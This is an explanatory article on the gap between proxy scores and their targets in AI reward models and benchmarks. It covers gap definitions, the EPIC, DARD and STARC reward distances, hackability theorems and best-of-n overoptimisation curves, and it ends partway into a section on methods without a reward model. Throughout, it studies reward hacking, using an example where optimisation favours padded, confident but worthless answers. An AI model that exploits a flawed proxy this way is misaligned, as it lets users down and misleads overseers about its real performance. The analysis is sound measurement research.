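# Measuring the gap between proxy and target in reward models and AI benchmarks

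## What are a proxy, a target and the gap between them?

Much of what people want from an AI system is hard to measure. Whether an answer helps depends on who asked and why, and whether a model programs well depends on how it would handle many programs that nobody has asked it to write yet. Developers therefore use scores that are easier to get. A proxy is a score that people use in place of something harder to measure, and the target is the thing the proxy stands for. For example, an exam mark is a proxy whose target is knowledge of the subject.

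AI development relies on two proxies in particular, reward models and benchmarks. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores in training. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers, buyers and regulators use the results to judge what a model can do. Either score can rise while its target stays the same or falls. Researchers usually call this discrepancy a gap, but they use the word for several different quantities, and the same proxy can do well on one and very badly on another.

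### Reward models

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as an important tool for deploying current machine-learning systems. First, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those picks, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Using comparisons makes sense because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write a formula for a good one.

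The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, so the comparisons determine the differences between scores but not the zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and not reading its raw score as an absolute amount of value.

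Training changes the policy, which is the system's probability of giving each possible answer to a request. The base policy is the policy before optimisation. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) writes R for the true, or intended, reward of an answer and R-hat for the proxy reward that the optimiser works with. Averaging each over the requests and the policy's answers gives J, the average true reward, and J-hat, the average proxy reward. Wahi notes that true reward is an idealisation. In practice, experimenters substitute an imperfect measure, such as independently written tests or expert review, and should say which they used.

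An invented example illustrates the notation. A user asks for help, and the base policy gives one of three kinds of answer. Good answers solve the problem, plain answers are somewhat useful, and padded answers are long, confident and worthless. The base policy rarely gives padded answers. Both rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Kind of answer | Probability under the base policy | True reward R | Proxy reward R-hat |
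|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Padded | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The average true reward is 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.69 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.0 = 0.576. The average proxy reward is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.526. The two averages are close, even though the reward model scores the worst answer highest.

### Benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. The metric matters as much as the task. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, counts a proposed edit as a success only if it passes two groups of tests. One group checks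 whether the edit fixes the issue, and the other checks that it has not broken unrelated code (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*).

A model's score of 70% on GSM8K measures its performance on those problems under a particular scoring rule. Concluding that the model is good at mathematical reasoning is an interpretation that needs its own evidence. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference for decades. They call the attribute a test is meant to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about that attribute. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which still supplies much of the vocabulary, argues that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores rather than to the test itself. The same benchmark can therefore support some claims better than others.

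### The gap in level

The most literal reading of "gap" is a subtraction. Wahi defines the signed gap for a policy as

g = J-hat − J

and in the three-answer case it comes to 0.526 − 0.576 = −0.05. The sign is worth a second look. Before any optimisation the proxy *understates* the true reward on average, since the reward model marks good answers down by 0.2 and good answers are common. The padded answer's error is five times as large, but it carries a weight of only one in a hundred.

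Errors in opposite directions cancel in a signed average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this by taking the absolute difference at each step before averaging, which in the example gives 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07. Suppose a second policy gives good answers half the time, plain answers 40% of the time and padded answers 10% of the time. Its average true reward and average proxy reward are both 0.66, so the signed gap is zero, even though one user in ten gets a worthless answer with a perfect proxy score. The average absolute error is 0.2.

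For benchmarks, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, define the gap as |B − C|, where B is a model's benchmark score and C is its competence at what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The absolute value applies to the overall score, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark overstates or understates the model's competence. They add that nobody can normally estimate the gap without an outside measurement of C.

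All of these subtractions require both numbers to be on the same scale. Adding 5 to every proxy reward in the three-answer case changes the signed gap from −0.05 to 4.95 but leaves every comparison between answers unchanged. Wahi therefore warns against using the gap to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration. Learned reward models inherently have this problem because their training data doesn't fix the zero point.

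Benchmarks have a similar problem. If C is the share of all grade-school word problems that a model would solve, then B and C are both percentages, and a 24-point difference between them is meaningful. But C has no obvious unit if it means usefulness to a working engineer, so we can't compute a difference. When the proxy and target have no defensible common scale, Ulurmak and Kurban advise reporting another measure, such as a calibration curve (which shows the target value for each proxy value), a measure of rank disagreement, or a change score.

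### Ranking and change

The level gap doesn't show whether the proxy puts things in the right order. Suppose three models score 60, 65 and 70 on a benchmark, and consider two possible sets of target values for them.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 60 | 65 | 70 | |
| Target values, order kept | 36 | 41 | 46 | 24 |
| Target values, order reversed | 45 | 42 | 39 | 23 |

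A buyer who picks the top scorer gets the best model if the target values are 36, 41 and 46, and the worst if they are 45, 42 and 39, even though the mean gap is slightly smaller in the second case. Level matters for other decisions. Even if the benchmark ranked the models perfectly, a regulator who requires a competence of at least 50 would wrongly pass all three on their benchmark scores, because their target values are below 50 in both cases.

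Ranking accuracy also depends on which pairs of answers are compared. In the three-answer case, the reward model correctly ranks good above plain but wrongly ranks padded above both, so it gets one of the three possible pairs right. But if a test set were built by randomly drawing pairs of different kinds of answer from the base policy, about 95% of the pairs would be good against plain, and the reward model's accuracy would be about 95%.

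The gap can also change between versions of a model. This happens in one of the table's two cases if A, B and C are successive versions of one model. Where the benchmark keeps their true order, it overstates every version by 24 points, so its ten-point rise reflects an equal rise in competence. Where it reverses their order, the benchmark rises by 10 while competence falls by 6, and the gap widens from 15 to 31. Wahi distinguishes these cases by reporting g for the optimised policy minus g for the base policy, alongside J and J-hat. If the proxy is the true reward plus a constant, this difference is zero and selecting by the proxy does no harm, however large the constant. In the three-answer case, a policy optimised until it gives only padded answers has a proxy reward of 1.0, a true reward of 0.0 and a gap 1.05 higher than at the start.

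Recent papers on reward models mostly use "gap" to mean a change, though their ways of computing it can give conflicting results. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) defines a "Goodhart gap", named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It divides proxy reward and true reward by their own starting values and subtracts one ratio from the other. This forces both onto a common scale and makes the gap zero at the start.

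Moving from the base policy to the second policy above raises proxy reward by about 25% and true reward by about 15%, so the Goodhart gap is about 0.11. The paper treats the accumulated positive gap as hacking damage, so it counts damage here even though true reward is rising. This is defensible because padded answers have become ten times as common. It is harder to defend the fact that the gap's sign depends on the proxy reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. If 5 is added to every proxy reward, the same change of policy gives a gap of about −0.12.

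*Better Call Reward* (2026), on models for legal reasoning, uses two other measures. The first is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent window of training, which should be near 1 and falls towards 0 or below as the proxy gets worse. It doesn't depend on the level of either reward. The second is the proxy's rise since the start of training minus the true reward's rise multiplied by a conversion factor. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't change this difference, which makes it safer than a ratio of starting values. Its weakness is the conversion factor, which the paper estimates from the first tenth of the run by assuming that proxy and true reward move in step there. As Wahi points out, an exploit can be present from the beginning, and the conversion factor would then include its effect.

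The definition of reward hacking also depends on the question being studied. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines hacking as occurring when any state and action has a proxy reward that greatly exceeds its true reward. The padded answer meets this definition before training begins. It does not yet show Wahi's signal of overoptimisation, which requires proxy reward to rise while true reward falls. Ulurmak and Kurban also define a second gap, the true value that a well-performing policy would achieve minus the true value that the actual policy achieves. For the base policy, compared with one that always gives good answers, this gap is 1.0 − 0.576 = 0.424. It measures regret, the true reward lost by not following a better policy. The formula doesn't include the proxy, so the gap can be large even when the proxy is perfect and the model is merely weak.

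### Two ways for a score to miss its target

No one can tell from these numbers what is wrong with the proxy. Messick's article names two basic faults and holds that every assessment has both to some extent. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something outside the construct, which can lower or raise them. A history exam in needlessly difficult prose is too hard for weak readers who know their history, and a reading test that uses a famous passage is too easy for anyone who already knows it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a newer example of irrelevant easiness, a test of how well people work with AI on which a candidate can copy the AI's answer.

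Both faults can occur in the three-answer case. A reward model might score good answers too low because it doesn't detect something that makes them good, such as a correct warning about an exception. This would be underrepresentation. It also scores padded answers higher for their length and confidence, which is irrelevant easiness.

Irrelevant variance both lowers and raises scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions, which makes scores too low. Because the audit focused on hard cases, that share does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it implies that at least 16% of all the problems are faulty. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes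 scores too high. The two errors could cancel in the overall percentage and leave a small level gap even though the benchmark measures its target poorly.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that might sway a reward model without improving the answer: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite it back, so that both versions carried the same traces of machine rewriting. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges chose between the versions. People also judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair decided by majority vote. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time overall, and the reward models' choices did so more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness.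 Across the features, the features' correlation with a strong reward model's choices was +0.36, and their correlation with human choices was −0.12.

The human samples are small, but the study compares the models' preferences with people's, which simpler studies fail to do. This comparison matters because a strong preference for a feature is an error only relative to a target. The reward models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but list formatting was also the feature on which they disagreed with people least, at about 15%, because people liked the lists too.

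So someone has to decide what the target includes, a question Messick calls tricky and contentious. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Length is a similar case for reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those people choose, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality. It also cites experiments in which weakening the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer. Some of the extra length was content, and a correction that removes length as such removes that content along with the padding.

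## How different are two reward functions before either is optimised?

A developer can test a reward model by training a policy on it and measuring how much true reward the policy earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It takes a lot of compute, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward model. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Comparing the two reward functions directly would expose the error before any policy is trained, but the comparison has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour.

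### Why subtraction misleads

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance can be large when two reward functions rank policies in the same order and small when they rank them in opposite orders. In the three-answer example, the true rewards for good, plain and padded answers are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.0. Multiplying them by 10 gives 10, 4 and 0, which are far from the originals but rank every policy in the same order. Multiplying the originals by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two reward functions that never differ by more than 0.02 on any answer but rank policies in opposite orders.

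Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward when action a takes the system from state s to state s′, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is minus the distance in metres to a door. Without discounting, a robot earns an extra 1 for each metre it moves towards the door and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. Pacing back and forth therefore earns nothing extra, and all routes from the same starting point to the door earn the same total bonus. With discounting, the extra reward over an endless run adds up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the robot does. So R and R′ can differ at every step and still have the same best policies. Gleave and colleagues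 build on a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that any other kind of addition changes the best policies for some reward and environment.

Language reward models have a simple version of the same problem, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary and can differ between requests. A correlation across answers to many requests would partly reflect these offsets, so it makes sense to subtract each request's average score first.

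### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Researchers have proposed three distances that ignore such changes. Each one canonicalises the rewards, replacing each reward function with a standard version shared by all its equivalents. It then normalises them to remove differences of scale and measures the distance between the results.

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the method of Gleave and colleagues. Its canonical version of a reward is

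C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A, all drawn independently. The added terms cancel the shaping. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, the reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes a constant.

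EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a chosen "coverage distribution". The distance between them is the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so EPIC needs no separate normalising step.

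A small EPIC distance limits regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, Gleave and colleagues prove that following π_B instead of π_A costs at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

in units of R_A, where ‖R_A‖ is the reward's overall size and D is the EPIC distance. K depends on coverage: no transition may be more than K times as common under either best policy as in the coverage distribution. The dynamics of the environment don't appear in EPIC, so the bound also applies to environments that nobody has tested, as long as K is finite there.

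In their maze experiment, two learned rewards had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy. Policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained on two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, scored −27 and −31. The gap in scores between the two pairs remained when the researchers moved the maze's wall.

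Because EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's training data includes nothing like this, so the value it assigns is more or less arbitrary. Exact canonicalisation is also feasible only in small environments because it needs every transition, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes.

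Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It keeps EPIC's structure but draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. On a simulated robot arm, policies trained on two learned rewards had average returns of 82 and 33. EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, with distances of 0.182 and 0.165 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064, but such a small difference would hardly warn anyone of such a large loss. DARD works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because it then mostly measures noise. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for it.

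Skalse and colleagues found that DARD can also depend on impossible transitions, because the last term in its formula pairs S′ with S″, which may not be reachable from S′. In their example, three states form a fixed loop, and two rewards agree on every possible transition. The rewards rank all policies identically, but DARD gives them a positive distance because they differ on impossible transitions.

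The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family of distances removes one more harmless difference. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this change S′-redistribution. Two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only by positive scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution, and a STARC distance is zero in exactly those cases.

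One way to canonicalise a reward function for STARC is to fix a policy, such as choosing actions at random, and calculate V(s), the expected future reward from each state s under that policy. The canonical reward is the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its norm, a measure of its overall size, and measures the distance between the two results. This method needs samples from the environment but no explicit model of it.

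The guarantee for STARC covers more than the best policies. Let J₁ be the average true reward, J₂ the average proxy reward and d the STARC distance. Whenever the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

for some constant U that depends on the environment and not on the rewards. There is a matching lower bound: some pair of policies that satisfies the same condition loses at least a constant L times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has neither property. Its bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A policy could lose nearly everything there was to gain and still satisfy the bound comfortably.

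Gleave and colleagues had argued that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies do equally well, and regret is zero for any pair of rewards. STARC avoids this problem because it applies to one environment at a time. A developer therefore has to recalculate the distance wherever the dynamics change, which is awkward when the deployment environment is unknown.

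### Do the distances track regret?

To compare the methods, Skalse and colleagues combined different ways of canonicalising, normalising and taking a distance into 223 candidate measures. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each candidate, they calculated the correlation between the distance and the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. For STARC, it was 0.856 with the same L2 norm and 0.873 with L1, which adds up absolute values instead of squares.

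STARC's canonicalisation method beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 matched comparisons. The choice of norms also mattered, since EPIC's method combined with poorly chosen norms had a correlation of only 0.052. The comparisons used small random environments, which aren't much like the settings where people use reward models, and the researchers call the results "indicative, but not conclusive".

Their test on a simulated robot arm shows that distances are hard to estimate when movement is continuous. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should be at distance 0, but sampling gave 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact negative. The order is right even though the values are badly wrong, so these estimates can be used to rank reward functions but not to certify that one is safe.

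A reward function's distance from a reference reward is informative only if the reference captures what people want, and it may not. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that have a language model write reward code for simulated robots, train policies on it and then revise the code. On one set of humanoid tasks, nine of the trained policies earned more than 75% of the environment's own reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

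### Accuracy and correlation in the three-answer example

Tests of language reward models usually report ranking accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a given distribution of answer pairs as the probability that

sign(R̂(y) − R̂(y′)) = sign(R(y) − R(y′))

where y and y′ are two answers to the same request and R̂ is the proxy reward. Only the order counts, and the size of the difference has no effect. The earlier figure of about 95% under the base policy leaves out pairs of the same kind. If those pairs stay in the test, they count as agreements, because both differences are zero, and the accuracy rises to 98%.

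Correlation does use the size of the differences. Under the base policy, the true and proxy rewards have a covariance of 0.0474 and standard deviations of 0.2804 and 0.1890, so their correlation is 0.0474 / (0.2804 × 0.1890), or about 0.89. With a single request and a single step, shaping only adds a constant, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance, √((1 − 0.89)/2) ≈ 0.23. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses the same simplification for rewards that depend only on the state.

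These are respectable numbers for a reward model that gives its highest score to a worthless answer. They change a great deal if the answers come from somewhere else:

| Source of answers (good / plain / padded) | Ranking accuracy | Correlation | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (30% / 69% / 1%) | 95% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Second policy from the earlier example (50% / 40% / 10%) | 69% | 0.36 | 0.57 |
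| Equal shares | 33% | −0.22 | 0.78 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Skalse and Abate's version of STARC gives 0.78 for every base policy because it weights all three kinds of answer equally.

EPIC's regret bound accounts for the difference through K. The proxy's best policy gives only padded answers, which make up 1% of the base policy's answers, so K is 100. Even for a single decision, the bound is then in the hundreds, while regret in this example can't exceed 1. The distance of 0.23 is correct for the base policy but gives no information about the policy that optimisation would produce. Accuracy has the same limitation, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that accuracy's link with regret can weaken when the test prompts differ from those the policy is later given.

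### When can a proxy never mislead?

Instead of measuring how far a proxy is from the true reward, one can ask whether improving it could ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

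If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other.

This is much stricter than ranking accuracy. Suppose an improved reward model scores good, plain and padded answers at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, so it ranks every pair of answers correctly. A policy that always gives plain answers has a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0.9. A policy that gives good answers half the time and padded answers the other half has a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.5. The proxy ranks the wrong policy higher because it scores plain answers too high relative to good ones.

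Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable pairs of reward functions are nearly unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A constant reward is trivial, with or without shaping added. The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, one rises while the other falls along some direction. A policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly in any direction, including that one.

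The same result holds even if we exclude bad policies and consider only those within any fixed margin of the proxy's optimum. It also holds for policies that are almost but not quite deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't randomise which rooms it cleans. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms together.

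The safe case depends on the robot not choosing at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 under the proxy, while one that cleans the kitchen scores 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the result for all policies is the relevant one for language models.

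For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has some unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, the visit counts lie on one line if three policies give good answers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and plain answers otherwise. Any non-trivial reward either rises or falls steadily along that line, so two such rewards rank the policies identically or in exact reverse.

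The definition is probably too strict to be a practical test, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts policies that training would never find, and it treats neglecting a good policy as seriously as favouring a harmful one. The improved reward model above is hackable, but its best policy gives only good answers, so optimising it fully would cause no regret. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and bases its own definition on correlation with the true reward. The theorem still shows that almost no imperfect proxy is safe over all policies, so safety has to come from limits on the policies or on the optimisation.

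### Low error and high regret

A reward model can have an arbitrarily small average error and still be unsafe to optimise, as small changes to the three-answer example show. Suppose the reward model scores good answers at 0.99 instead of 0.8, and only one in ten thousand of the base policy's answers is padded. The average absolute error falls from 0.07 to about 0.003. The policy with the highest proxy reward still gives only padded answers, and its regret is still 1, the largest possible. Making padded answers even rarer and the score for good answers more accurate would bring the error as close to zero as we like without reducing the regret.

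Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this fault on purpose. "Mirage" matches the true reward everywhere in their maze except near one spot, where it gives a larger reward than the real goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal reaches it even less often. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, smaller than that of any learned reward they tested. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30, about as bad as the policy trained on the worst learned reward. The distance rose to 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which got around the maze's wall and then wandered.

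Low regret is guaranteed when the average error is small compared with the probability of the rarest answer. If the average absolute error is e and every answer has a probability of at least p, no single answer's error can exceed e/p. The proxy's score is then at most e/p too high for the policy it ranks first and at most e/p too low for the truly best policy, so regret is at most 2e/p. In the original example this bound is 2 × 0.07 / 0.01 = 14, which is too large to be useful. Guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0005. A language model can give an enormous number of different answers, most with a probability close to zero, so in practice no test could show that the error is small enough.

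Limiting the policy gives a more useful guarantee. If no answer may become more than K times as likely as it was under the base policy, the average error under the new policy is at most Ke. The regret relative to the best policy that obeys the same limit is at most 2Ke. With K = 2, the three-answer example has a bound of 0.28, and padded answers can make up at most 2% of the total.

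## How does true reward change as a proxy is optimised harder?

The limits above cap how much true reward a policy can lose, but they don't show when the loss begins. To find out, researchers optimise the proxy in steps and measure both rewards at each step. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Increasing n optimises the proxy harder without training a new policy.

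### Best-of-n in the three-answer example

A padded answer wins whenever at least one of the n draws is padded, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. A plain answer wins only if every draw is plain, which has probability 0.69^n. A good answer wins the rest of the time. The average rewards are therefore

J(n) = 0.99^n − 0.6 × 0.69^n

J-hat(n) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.99^n − 0.4 × 0.69^n

| n | True reward J | Proxy reward J-hat | Padded answers | KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n |
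|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.526 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.717 | 4% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.892 | 0.803 | 9% | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| 30 | 0.740 | 0.852 | 26% | 1.52 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.927 | 63% | 2.70 | 3.62 |

The proxy reward rises throughout as n increases. At first, extra draws mostly replace plain answers with good ones, but after n = 9 they mostly replace good answers with padded ones, and overoptimisation begins. From n = 55 onwards, users would do better with a single unselected answer.

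The level gap doesn't help locate the peak in true reward. At n = 9 the proxy is still 0.09 below true reward. The proxy doesn't exceed true reward until n = 19, when true reward has already fallen to 0.826.

The last two columns describe how far the policy has moved from the base policy. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the new and base policies, and log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 if the two policies are identical. Calculating it exactly requires the probability of every answer, so researchers usually use the formula in the last column.

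Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If the base policy has only two equally likely answers, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-answer example, the KL divergence is at most log 100, or about 4.6, which corresponds to a policy that gives only padded answers. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers and moderate n, but can be far off when a request has a few short, likely answers.

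### Curves from a gold reward model

Tracing such a curve for a real reward model would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, but it can score as many answers as the experiment needs.

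Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues set the base policy's average reward to 0, wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the initial rise and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. Both values differ by method and reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. This second formula can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

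Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. The curve then correctly predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so their laws predict true reward but not the size of the gap between proxy and true reward.

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, which means that the peak comes later if α is fixed. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size. These trends were roughly logarithmic in the number of parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved gold reward, but the coefficients followed no clear trend.

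A larger policy was not more prone to overoptimisation. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can't be compared by their KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence both to reach the peak in gold reward and to pass it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

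Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the base policy. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

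They also used the reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons along the way. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is higher by βd log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They did not test either assumption over several rounds.

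These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for a single question can look quite different. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 draws was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 draws it was a tornado, at −0.34, and among 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55, which is higher than the sponge's gold score.

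### Methods without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. IPO and SLiC do the same with different loss functions. Because these methods have no separate proxy to exploit, they might seem immune to overoptimisation.

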